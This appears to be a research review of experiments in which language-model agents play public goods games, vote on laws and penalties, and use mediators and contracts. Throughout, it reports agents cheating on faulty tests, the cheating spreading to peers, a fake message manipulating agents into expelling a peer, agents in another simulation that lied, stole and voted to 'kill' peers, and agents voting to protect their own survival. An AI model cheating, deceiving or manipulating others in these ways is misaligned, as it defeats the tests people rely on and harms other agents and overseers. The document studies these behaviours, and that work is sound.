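Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from a single agent. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record didn't label anything as accepted or rejected. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That gap may overstate the influence of neighbors, because if cheating was easier on some problems, the networks working on them would have had both more cheaters and more agents next to one. The experiments with planted records don't have this weakness, and their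 effects were also large.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings about the faulty test. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating with the warnings, compared with 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate test on teams, 82% of warned agents cheated when the record labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when there was no label.

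Some models didn't copy cheating at all. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), a randomized experiment, also found large differences between models, though the average effect of a peer's message was small. Across all models, 62.9% of agents cheated when the peer said nothing, 66.2% when it encouraged cheating and 55.7% when it encouraged honesty. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini nearly always did, whatever the peer wrote. DeepSeek was more easily swayed. It cheated 78% of the time when the peer said nothing, 98% when the peer encouraged cheating and 45% when the peer encouraged honesty.

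### What this means for agents left uncovered

The theory of partial institutions assumes that the group loses only the outsider's own contribution. If members copy the outsider, the loss could be several times larger. In that respect, a non-member is more like an agent whose cheating the system has accepted than one whose cheating was rejected, because the non-member keeps its tokens openly and nobody is allowed to fine it.

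But copying may be less common in a partial institution, because members who free-ride pay a fine, whereas Vaid's agents faced no stated penalty of their own. Free riding also requires no special method, so there is nothing to learn from watching someone do it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5% of the time for 20 rounds without a manager, even though Qwen agents on their own contributed nothing. Groups with both Qwen and Grok did worse, and both models drifted towards contributing nothing. A single agent outside the rules may therefore be harmless even if two would reduce cooperation.

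An institution could also control what its members see by publicizing fines, as the results from Okamoto and colleagues suggest, or by keeping violations out of the shared record, as Vaid's results suggest. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops others from copying it. Both measures might keep the outsider's advantage from spreading, though neither would remove it.

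### Do models object to unequal outcomes?

Several experiments suggest that models are stricter about fairness than people are. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), people and four language models watched one player divide 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the first player's earnings. People punished more often when the division was more unequal, and less often when punishing took more points. The models punished more often than people overall. Their punishment rate jumped when the division went from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high for more unequal divisions. The number of points required also affected the models less, although the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people in this respect.

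*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task. DeepSeek-V3 punished unequal divisions at a high rate almost regardless of cost, but Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished anyone. The researchers also gave some agents a heavier burden than others for the same task, which is roughly the position of members who support an outsider. This reduced the stated willingness of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 agents to help by 19% to 23%. In a network where a fifth of the agents carried the heavier burden, most of the others also reported unfairness by round 10 of 30. However, the agents only rated their willingness on a seven-point scale, and they gave up nothing by choosing a high rating.

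Other results suggest that models tolerate inequality. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 for the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently. In one example, there are three goods, which one person values at 45, 20 and 35 and another values at 35, 40 and 25. The most equal division leaves one good unused and gives each person a share worth 35 to them. The most efficient division gives them shares worth 80 and 40. In problems of this kind, people often chose the most equal division, but the models rarely did unless it was also envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's share. When there was also money to hand out, which could have made the shares more equal, all the models except GPT-4o put efficiency first.

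Only one of these studies, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025), estimated the two parameters of inequity aversion. It had Google's Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game and estimated α, the aversion to being behind, at 0.454 and β, the aversion to being ahead, at 0.542. By these estimates, the model dislikes being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

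They describe this α as much lower than the human one, which they put at 0.6 to 1.0. But it's almost identical to Nunnari and Pozzi's average of 0.467, so only the β is unusual. The α may also be too high. Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, and a player who accepts 1 point out of 10 must have an α of at most

1 / (9 − 1) = 0.125

Many of the games divided smaller sums, where a single point is a large share, so accepting one point is weak evidence about α. The value of β is also uncertain, because a player with a β above 0.5 would offer an equal split, but so would a selfish player who expected the other to refuse anything less.

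### Why the results conflict

These experiments gave the models different roles. Liu and colleagues' agents judged a division between two other players, Hosseini and Khanna's models divided goods among other people, and Gemma played for its own points. The Fehr–Schmidt formula describes only how players compare themselves with others. It can't explain the jump in punishment between 15–15 and 16–14, because an observer with 10 points is behind the other two players by a total of 10 points in both cases. The models behaved more as if they were applying a rule against unequal divisions than as if they had a high α.

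Qwen-2.5-7B appears at both extremes. It rarely punished unfairness towards others in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but in the ultimatum games of *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, it refused offers to itself of up to 33 points out of 100 and accepted offers of 37 or more. A person who did the same would have an estimated α between about 1 and 1.4, which is well above average.

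GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seldom came up with equal divisions themselves, but they consistently picked them when Hosseini and Khanna gave them a list of options. The models may simply have had trouble finding an equal division, which is harder than recognizing one. When the prompt didn't ask for fairness, they mostly chose the division with the largest total.

Liu and colleagues also asked people and models to rate their emotions before deciding. Without this question, both punished less, and the drop was larger for three of the four models than for people. Some of the strictness in the main results therefore comes from the question.

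Refusals also may not reflect a preference at all. In a second version of the benchmark's ultimatum game, a player who refused an offer received 40 points, so even a purely selfish player should have refused anything lower. Only one of the twelve models, a small reasoning model, set its cutoff correctly. Qwen2.5-14B had refused offers of up to 33 when refusing earned no points, but now refused only the lowest offer, 10, and accepted 20 when it could have had 40. An α calculated from this model's original refusals would imply a dislike of inequality that its other choices contradict.

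### What the models might do in the institution formation game

No published experiment appears to have tested language models on the institution formation game. The agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment chose between two separate groups, and those in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* could not choose whether the manager's power applied to them. But the payoffs of the Amsterdam games show what each pattern above would lead to.

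A model with a low α should accept partial institutions. At Gemma's estimated α of 0.454, membership of a three-player institution in the low-return game is worth 23.3 − 6.9 × 0.454, or about 20.2 tokens, barely more than the 20 it would get without an institution. If its α is really 0.125, membership is worth 22.5 tokens and is clearly the better option.

A high β makes staying outside an institution less attractive. In the low-return game, an outsider earns 44 tokens when the other three players form an institution, but at Gemma's β of 0.542 these are worth only about 32.8. The gain from staying out shrinks from 12.5 tokens to 1.3, which would still be enough to keep Gemma out. In the high-return game, an outsider with a β above 0.35 contributes everything voluntarily, so a partial institution would lose almost nothing by leaving Gemma out. Four such players could do without an institution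 if each expected the others to contribute.

A model that cares only about the group's total would join whenever it could, because its contribution is worth more to the group than to itself. In the low-return game, it would accept even a two-member institution, which would raise the group's total from 80 tokens to 102 but leave the two members worse off. This willingness to join at a loss would make the model easy to exploit.

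A strict enforcer of equality would instead veto any institution that left someone out. A model that punishes a 16–14 split almost regardless of cost might refuse even a three-member institution in the high-return game, where it would lose a lot by refusing. If all the agents were strict enforcers and held themselves to the same standard, they would all join the institution.

Hosseini and Khanna found that models often favored efficiency but also gave it up to avoid envy, in some problems by discarding a good that nobody valued much. Members of a partial institution would always prefer the outsider's payoff to their own, so a model would refuse such an institution if it put avoiding envy first, but might accept it if it favored efficiency.

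The table shows the predictions for each type of player. The column on joining assumes that the other three would go ahead without it.

| What the player cares about | Joins three others, low return | Accepts two members, low return | Accepts three members, low return | Accepts three members, high return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own tokens | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inequality, with Gemma's estimated α and β | No, but nearly | No | Yes, barely | Yes |
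| The group's total | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equality at any cost | Yes | No | No | No |

Researchers could therefore use a few votes to distinguish these types. Because wording and the order of options have changed results so much in other games, they would need to repeat the votes with different labels and layouts. They would also need to vary what players earn when an institution fails. If a model voted the same way even when refusing meant earning much less, it could be applying a strict rule or repeating a habitual answer. Its votes on full institutions would help show which.

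## Agents that write and vote on their own penalties

In the institution formation game, the experimenter sets the penalty and the players decide only whether to accept it. Two experiments from 2026 let language-model agents write the penalties too. The agents wrote many, but in one experiment nothing enforced them, and in the other the agents voted down nearly every law that would have expelled somebody immediately. Nobody could opt out of a rule that passed, so the experiments don't directly test partial institutions, but they do show what kinds of penalty agents will propose and accept.

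### A constitution for six agents

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules that a search program found for them. In its public goods game, six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each received 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds. The pool was multiplied by 1.5 and shared among the remaining players. An agent could also spend up to 3 tokens to punish another, and each token spent took 3 from the target. Every ten rounds, an overseer eliminated the poorest player.

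Ten groups played without a constitution. Another ten started with a blank one and could amend it every ten rounds. Each agent could propose up to two amendments, and the group voted on them by simple majority, without debate. The last ten groups received a finished constitution produced by a search program, which had a language model write and revise rules, tested them in simulated games and kept the most successful.

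Niranjani and colleagues scored each group's stability as

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

where P is the group's wealth compared with what full contribution would earn, V is the share of players who survive (always a third in this game), and C is the share of tokens spent on punishment. Eliminated players stop earning, so a group that always contributes everything scores about 0.475.

| Pool multiplier | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Rules from the search |
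|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search had produced three rules: contribute all 10 tokens, spend one token to punish a player who contributed less, and announce every round that you will contribute fully. With a multiplier of 1.5, these rules worked almost perfectly. With a multiplier of 0.75, each token contributed lost a quarter of its value, but the agents kept obeying the rules and ended up with the lowest score of the three.

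In a second game, where agents gathered resources on a grid, the rules found by the search again did better than the agents' own (0.458 against 0.319). Neither kind of constitution helped in a third game, which was about trading.

### Did the agents avoid punishment?

Niranjani and colleagues report that 30 groups wrote their own rules, ten in each of three games, and none proposed punishment. They conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to pass sanctions against their own members.

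Niranjani and colleagues found penalties in 29 of the 30 final constitutions. One rule took 5% from anyone who contributed less than a set amount. Another, in the grid game, cut the resources of agents who missed a quota and assigned them a mentor. The researchers don't count these as punishment because they define punishment as a member paying to reduce another member's earnings. The agents had instead proposed central punishment, apparently assuming that the overseer or the game would apply it, but nothing in the simulation did. So the constitutions lacked punishment that members pay for and carry out themselves, and reluctance to penalize members can't fully explain why.

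The prompts may be part of the reason. The printed prompt for proposing amendments doesn't mention that agents can spend tokens on punishment, while the search program's instructions described this option in detail and explained why agents gain from free riding.

The agents also seem to have punished each other during the game. The paper's tables list C as zero in every public goods game, which would mean that nobody spent tokens on punishment, but the other published figures contradict this. With a multiplier of 1, contributions don't change a group's total tokens, so only punishment can make a group poorer. Compared with groups using the search's rules, groups without a constitution ended up about 13% poorer, and groups with their own rules about 2.5% poorer. The stability scores are also lower than the formula gives when C is zero, by almost exactly the amount that this much punishment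 would lower them.

Working backwards from the published scores gives a rough picture of what the groups did:

| | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens contributed, multiplier 1.5 | 12% | 35% | 98% |
| Share of tokens contributed, multiplier 0.75 | 1% | 35% | 99% |
| Tokens spent on punishment per game, multiplier 1.5 | 45 | 28 | 0 |
| Tokens spent on punishment per game, multiplier 0.75 | 72 | 16 | 0 |

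If these estimates are right, agents without a constitution punished each other the most. They may have been trying to avoid elimination rather than to enforce cooperation. The overseer eliminates the poorest player, so an agent can improve its chances by paying 1 token to take 3 from a rival, whatever the rival has contributed.

The estimates also cast doubt on another of the paper's conclusions, that agents' own rules adapt to changing incentives. Groups with their own rules contributed about a third of their tokens whether contributing created value or destroyed it. At the lower multiplier, these groups did better than groups without a constitution only because they wasted less on punishment. Still, their unenforced rules seem to have nearly tripled contributions at the higher multiplier. The mild fine in St. Gallen also worked much better than its size would suggest when a group had voted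 for it.

It's unclear whether the punishment rule in the search's constitution contributed to the constitution's success. In a group of six, a player who kept all 10 tokens would gain 7.5 but could lose 15 if the other five each punished it once, so the threat was large enough to outweigh the gain. But the agents may have contributed everything just because they were instructed to. Running the same constitution without the punishment rule would show whether the rule mattered.

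### Laws written as code

In Rehm's (2026) *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the agents' rules do take effect. Five agents share a simulated lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round. An agent that falls short can use its savings, but if these run out, it starves and leaves the game. The fish left in the lake double every round, up to the lake's capacity. Each round has five steps:

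1. The agents decide how many fish to catch, and then discuss what rules they need.
2. An agent can propose a law, written as a short Python program. Laws can limit catches, move fish between agents' accounts and a shared treasury, change the penalty for breaking a limit, or expel members.
3. A checker runs the program on a copy of the game. If the law breaks the game's basic rules, for example by creating fish out of nothing, its author gets up to two chances to fix it.
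4. The agents vote by majority. They see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, including the name of anyone it would expel, but not the code.
5. If the law passes, it runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with 40 games in each condition, and measured success as the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Expelled agents didn't count as starved.

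| Fish available | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for all five agents | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five, with careful saving | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Enough for only four | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement when fish were plentiful looks significant by itself (p = 0.035), but not after correction for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21). When fish were scarce, the laws made almost no difference.

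The agents were willing to limit and penalize themselves. By default, the game confiscates any catch above a legal limit, so a catch limit comes with a penalty that removes the gain from overfishing. Rehm doesn't report separately on laws that changed the penalty or imposed other fines, so the results for catch limits are the best available evidence on ordinary penalties.

| Type of law | Share of all proposals | Share that passed |
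|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare, such as support from the treasury | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the name on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| Other | 2.5% | 18.5% |

The game also caught every violation and applied every penalty without charging members for enforcement, so they never faced the second-order problem of who should fund it. The votes show that agents will accept penalties that apply to everyone, but not that they would fund the enforcement.

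### Why so few expulsions passed

When the lake could feed only four agents, expelling one early could have saved the rest. In these games, the agents proposed 118 laws that would have expelled members immediately, but passed only two. Self-interest explains part of this, since agents voted for only 6% of the laws that would have expelled them. But they also voted for only 18% of the laws that would have expelled others and spared them, even though a selfish agent should want fewer agents sharing the food.

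Many of these laws were also poorly designed. Of the 118, 91 would have expelled two or more members, although a healthy lake could feed four. An overfished lake feeds fewer, so some of the larger expulsions may have been necessary by then. Only one of the 91 passed. It was written by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and expelled four of the group's five members, including that agent. Three of those four voted yes. A comment in the code described a "fair lottery", but the program ranked members by how long they had been in the game. The group was the only one of the 40 in that condition to finish without anyone starving.

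When Rehm gave one agent the power to pass laws without a vote, every proposed expulsion took effect, but only 15% of groups succeeded, so voting wasn't the only obstacle to survival. When the agents could reason at length before deciding, they passed 62% of proposals instead of 24%, and 27.5% of groups succeeded, all with some members expelled. Groups that started with 100 fish in the treasury succeeded at the same rate, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. With fish to share out, the agents hardly ever proposed expelling anyone.

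### What the voters objected to

To find out what made agents reject an expulsion, Rehm took a law that had passed in one game and put different versions of it to a vote. A version that expelled a named agent immediately received 8% of votes in favor. Another version, which left the list of effects blank and applied the same clause only if the lake fell to 10 fish, received 55%.

The summary mentioned the expulsion, and two-thirds of the agents brought it up when they explained their votes on the deferred version, so the voters hadn't simply missed the clause. When Rehm showed them the full code instead of the summary, support fell for both versions, but the gap between them remained.

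A follow-up tested naming and timing separately:

| | Immediate, no name | Immediate, named | Deferred, no name | Deferred, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law would expel another agent | 16.0% | 14.8% | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| Law would expel the voter | 14.0% | 3.8% | 53.8% | 15.3% |

Timing mattered more than whether the ballot named the law's target. Naming another agent made little difference to support on average, though some models became more supportive and others less. Support fell sharply when the ballot named the voter.

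Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs. But deferring an expulsion also makes it less likely to happen, because the lake may never fall to 10 fish. In the full games, only 24 of the 66 deferred expulsion laws that passed were in games that later expelled someone, compared with 28 of the 31 laws that named a victim. An agent could reasonably accept a harsh emergency rule that may never apply and still refuse to expel somebody today. Testing an immediate expulsion with the same probability of taking effect would show how much of the difference comes from presentation.

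The results partly fit the idea that agents, like people, prefer rules that treat everyone equally. Rehm's agents rejected laws that singled someone out, much as the players in Amsterdam rejected institutions that left someone out. But expulsion is far harsher than a catch limit, so the agents may have objected to its severity rather than to the unequal treatment. A small fine on one named agent would be a better test.

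Expulsion in these games was also usually a sacrifice rather than a punishment. The law that Rehm reused expels an agent for catching too few fish to live on, which is not really an offense. In a separate experiment with 5,760 votes on a simpler expulsion law, Rehm added different notes to the prompt. The table shows how often agents voted for expulsion, averaged over three levels of scarcity.

| Note added to the prompt | Expelling another agent | Expelling the voter |
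|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% |
| The expelled agent will be fine elsewhere | 51.2% | 21.2% |
| The expelled agent will not survive for long | 39.6% | 7.9% |
| Expulsion requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Sacrifice for the community is a virtue | 56.2% | 51.2% |
| Your own survival comes first | 62.9% | 0.8% |

The due-process note allowed expulsion only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. It reduced support for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points, while news that the agent would probably die reduced it by 10. The proposed law met none of the note's conditions, so agents that voted no may just have been following the note. This makes it hard to generalize from these refusals to sanctions against free riders. Rehm didn't test whether agents would expel a proven overfisher after a warning, and they might well be more willing to.

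I doubt a general reluctance to punish explains the votes in either experiment. The agents proposed penalties freely, adopted catch limits and, under the simpler law, voted for half of the expulsions of other agents. They protected themselves when they could see they were the target, but one sentence about sacrifice more than tripled their willingness to be expelled.

False information can also sway these votes. Rehm searched for a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to expel another agent when fish were plentiful. The most effective was a fake official correction claiming that fish were scarce, that the other agent had agreed to leave and that it would receive support. Votes for expulsion rose from 3 of 40 to 37 of 40. Something similar may have happened in a simulation by the startup Emergence. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated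 experiment* that agents there accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

### Enforcement without instructions

Some agents try to enforce rules without being asked. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. Their instructions prohibited cheating but did not assign any agent to police it. When some agents began to cheat, 24 others objected. They warned their peers, filed bug reports, suggested fixes and demanded that the organizers disqualify the cheaters. One said it would stop working on proofs until the problem was resolved.

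That boycott hurt the agent that carried it out, as peer punishment hurts the punisher, but it did not hurt the cheaters. The objectors failed because they could not remove fraudulent work or penalize anyone, and nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (2026) reports that the researchers recommend graduated sanctions and rules for making collective decisions.

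Agents can misuse the power to punish. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors. A vote also might not have protected the objectors in the DeepMind experiment. They outnumbered the 14 cheaters, but the other 62 agents hadn't noticed the cheating, so the result would have depended on whom those 62 believed.

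## Mediators and contracts that bind only those who opt in

Software agents can hand a decision over to a program that carries out an agreement automatically, so nobody can break it and nobody has to spend resources punishing violations. But each agent still has to decide whether to hand over its decision. In the Amsterdam experiment, players voted down most partial institutions even though the institutions contributed their members' tokens automatically.

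### A mediator in the prisoner's dilemma

A mediator is a program that plays for every agent that delegates its move. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe it as reliable but unable to enforce anything, since agents can always play for themselves. In the simplest version, everyone knows in advance what the mediator will do for each possible set of delegating agents.

In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player nothing. Defecting is always better for the individual, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each. With a mediator, each player can also delegate the choice. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The table shows what player A earns.

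| | B defects | B cooperates | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A delegates | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Delegating never earns A less than defecting, and it earns more if B delegates too. A doesn't need to trust B, only the mediator.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents and a mediator together on a game of this kind. Without the mediator, the agents almost always defected. With it, they delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate only when both agents had delegated.

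A mediator that only gives advice would not have this effect. In *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015), players can ask for a recommendation and then do something else. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player would defect even if advised to cooperate.

### When only some agents delegate

With two players, the mediator never cooperates unless both opt in, so neither can free-ride by staying out. But in a group of three, two agents can cooperate while the third stays out and still benefits.

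In Ivanov and colleagues' public goods game, three agents each have 1 unit. The game doubles whatever they contribute and shares it equally, so each contributed unit returns two-thirds of a unit to every agent. A mediator that maximizes its members' total payoff will contribute their units whenever at least two agents delegate to it. If exactly two delegate, each of them gains 1/3, while the outsider gains 4/3. The outsider would gain only 1 by joining, so it stays out.

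The proposed solution makes the mediator contribute less often when an agent doesn't delegate. If only two agents delegate, it contributes for them with 75% probability. Each member's expected gain falls to 1/4, and the outsider's falls to 1, which is what it would gain by joining. Any lower probability would make joining strictly better.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator to maximize its members' payoffs while making sure that agents did not gain by staying out. The mediator learned this probability, 77%, from that training rather than being programmed with it. The table compares this mediator with one trained only to maximize its members' total payoff.

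| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediator that maximizes members' total** | | | |
| Agents that delegated | 66% | 16% | 12% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 65% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| **Mediator that also deters free riding** | | | |
| Agents that delegated | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 89% | 83% | 82% |

With three agents, the first mediator ended up with two members, the threshold size that the theory of partial institutions predicts. In the two larger groups, a coalition needed six members to make a profit, and the agents never came close to that number. They were probably stuck in the equilibrium with no institution, where one more agent joining makes no difference.

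Making agents delegate for longer can also deter free riding. In a ten-turn version with three agents, each agent could contribute half of what it had on every turn, so wealth could compound. When agents could decide afresh on each turn, 67% delegated to the mediator that only maximized its members' total, compared with 99% when they had to decide once for the whole game. If all three delegate throughout, each ends up with about 58 units. An agent that stays out for all ten turns ends up with about 16, because the two members' wealth grows much more slowly without its contributions. But this advantage depends on compounding, because in a game that repeats the same payoffs, an outsider gains on every turn, however long the commitment lasts.

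An agent may also stay out because the mediator's terms are bad for it. In another of the researchers' games, one player could sacrifice its whole payoff to give the other 5 points, which produced a higher total than cooperation (2 points each). A mediator that maximized the total chose the sacrifice, so the agent that would have been left with nothing hardly ever delegated. A mediator trained to make delegating worthwhile for both agents mixed cooperation with sacrifice. Both then delegated at least 98% of the time, although one earned about 3.2 points and the other about 1.2, slightly more than the 1 point each would get if both defected.

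### Contracts that transfer payoffs

A contract leaves agents free to choose their own moves but changes what those moves earn. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, define a contract as a set of automatic transfers between agents that add up to zero. Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma above makes a player who defects against a cooperator pay the cooperator 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 points instead of 3, less than the 2 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 1.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 for defecting too, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The defector's payment goes to the other player, whereas fines in the peer punishment experiments destroyed tokens.

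In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, one agent proposes a contract, and if any other agent refuses it, they all play the original game. They proved that if the agents can write a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. The proposer must leave the others at least as well off as they would be without the contract, but it keeps the rest, so it benefits from making the total as large as possible.

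This also means the proposer can take the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner would accept a contract that left it with 1 point and gave the proposer 3. A partner who dislikes being behind would refuse. At the average α of 0.467 from human experiments, that partner would need about 1.5 points to accept, leaving the proposer about 2.5. Tewolde and colleagues note that the contracts in a more detailed treatment, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), can rule out inefficient outcomes but may divide the gains very unequally.

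Requiring unanimous consent keeps outsiders from free riding. It works like a minimum participation rule set at 100%, so it never produces a partial institution, but one agent's refusal leaves the whole group without a contract. If three of the four database agents signed a contract among themselves, they could make each other contribute but could not charge the fourth for staying out.

The other three agents could, however, pay the fourth to join. In the low-return game without monitoring costs, the fourth agent loses 12 tokens by joining, while each of the other three gains 8. If the three each paid it 5 tokens, each of the four would end up 3 tokens better off. But the last agent to join would then earn even more than a free rider, so every agent would have a stronger reason to hold out.

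### Language models choose their own terms

CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares mediators and contracts with two other ways of sustaining cooperation, repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players meet again and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Under reputation, players meet new partners and see a record of those partners' earlier games. The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a pricing game in which each player gains by undercutting the other. The researchers prompted them to maximize their own points and ran every possible combination of models three times.

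The agents also wrote the terms of the mediators and contracts. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract. A mediator proposal specified what the mediator would do for each number of delegating players, and a contract proposal specified a payment for each action. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes won. Each agent decided separately whether to delegate to the winning mediator, but a contract took effect only if every player signed it.

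The table shows earnings on a scale where 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which more successful models gradually replace less successful ones.

| | All four games | Public goods game | Public goods game after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | 10% | – |
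| Reputation, partners' own games only | 32% | 17% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 88% | 100% |

In the public goods game, mediators and contracts both needed all three players to take part for cooperation to be worthwhile. Agents nearly always signed the winning contract, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator and were the main obstacles to its success. Only about 30% of randomly chosen trios contain neither model. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was its best option but still randomized its choice to stay unpredictable. Contributing was at least as good as withholding, whatever the others did, under 94% of proposed contracts, while the mediators that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 proposed often failed to make full delegation stable.

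Contracts also moved points between players, not always fairly. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's results varied so much between repetitions that a few lopsided games could explain its low average. The agents almost never mentioned inequality in their written reasoning, but their prompts told them to maximize their own points, so we can't tell whether they would have objected to it without that instruction.

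Mediation was the only part of CoopEval that allowed partial adoption, but the payoffs made a partial coalition pointless. Each contributed point returned 0.5 to every player, so if two members contributed, they would earn 1 point each, the same as if nobody contributed, while the outsider would earn 2. A sensible mediator therefore contributes only when all three players delegate, and two members lose nothing by insisting that the third join. In Amsterdam, three willing players had to give up a profitable institution to insist on full participation. A game with four players and a return of 0.4 would better test whether language models do the same.

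The perfect scores after selection also provide little evidence about what happens when outsiders persist, because the simulation reduced the share of models that did badly, including those that failed to delegate. In most real settings, members can't replace an agent that refuses to join.

### Mediation, punishment and regulation in a marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares mediation with punishment in a simulated market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it or take the goods without delivering anything in return. Starting in round 51, the researchers added 16 programmed cheaters in three batches, bringing the market to 34 traders.

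The agents could message each other in all eight markets, seven of which also had one of the arrangements below. The totals are the average utility of the original agents.

| Arrangement | How it works | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carries out a trade if both sides delegate | 359 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents can drop trading partners and request new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
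| Regulator | Warns, fines and then suspends offenders | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | – | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Charge 6 units for failing to deliver | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Shows everyone a score for each agent | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | Agents pay 1 unit to file a complaint | 206 | 852 |
| Voluntary punishment | Agents pay 1 unit to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

The regulator had power over every trader, and agents in its market earned nearly twice as much as those who had to punish each other. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result of voluntary punishment to the second-order free-rider problem, in which agents leave punishment to others. But if that were the only problem, these agents should have earned about as much as agents who could only send messages. They earned 41% less than that group in the first 50 rounds, before any cheaters arrived. Spending on punishment,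 or a loss of trade caused by it, seems a better explanation, though the published totals don't separate the two.

The contracts did worse than those in CoopEval, partly because they took more work. Agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each deal, and they completed 2,717 trades in the market with contracts, compared with 12,563 in the market with messages only. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due. The mediator charged no fee and needed only one decision from each side.

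Agents used the mediator for only 58% of trades, yet the market with the mediator did best. Partial adoption was less of a problem because a trade benefits only the two agents involved. An agent that refuses to delegate to the mediator gets no share of other agents' mediated trades, and potential partners can refuse to deal with it. In Erfurt, the group with sanctions had the same advantage.

Earnings were also less equal in the mediator's market than in the regulator's, with Gini coefficients of 0.221 and 0.068 (0 means everyone earns the same). Ng and Shen ran each market only once, so smaller differences, such as the 7% between the regulator and messages alone, could be due to chance. The gap between the regulator and voluntary punishment is much larger and appeared in every 50-round period.

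### Terms that depend on who has joined

When outsiders share the benefits, making members comply automatically doesn't change an outsider's choice. To change it, the mediator has to contribute less when somebody hasn't joined.

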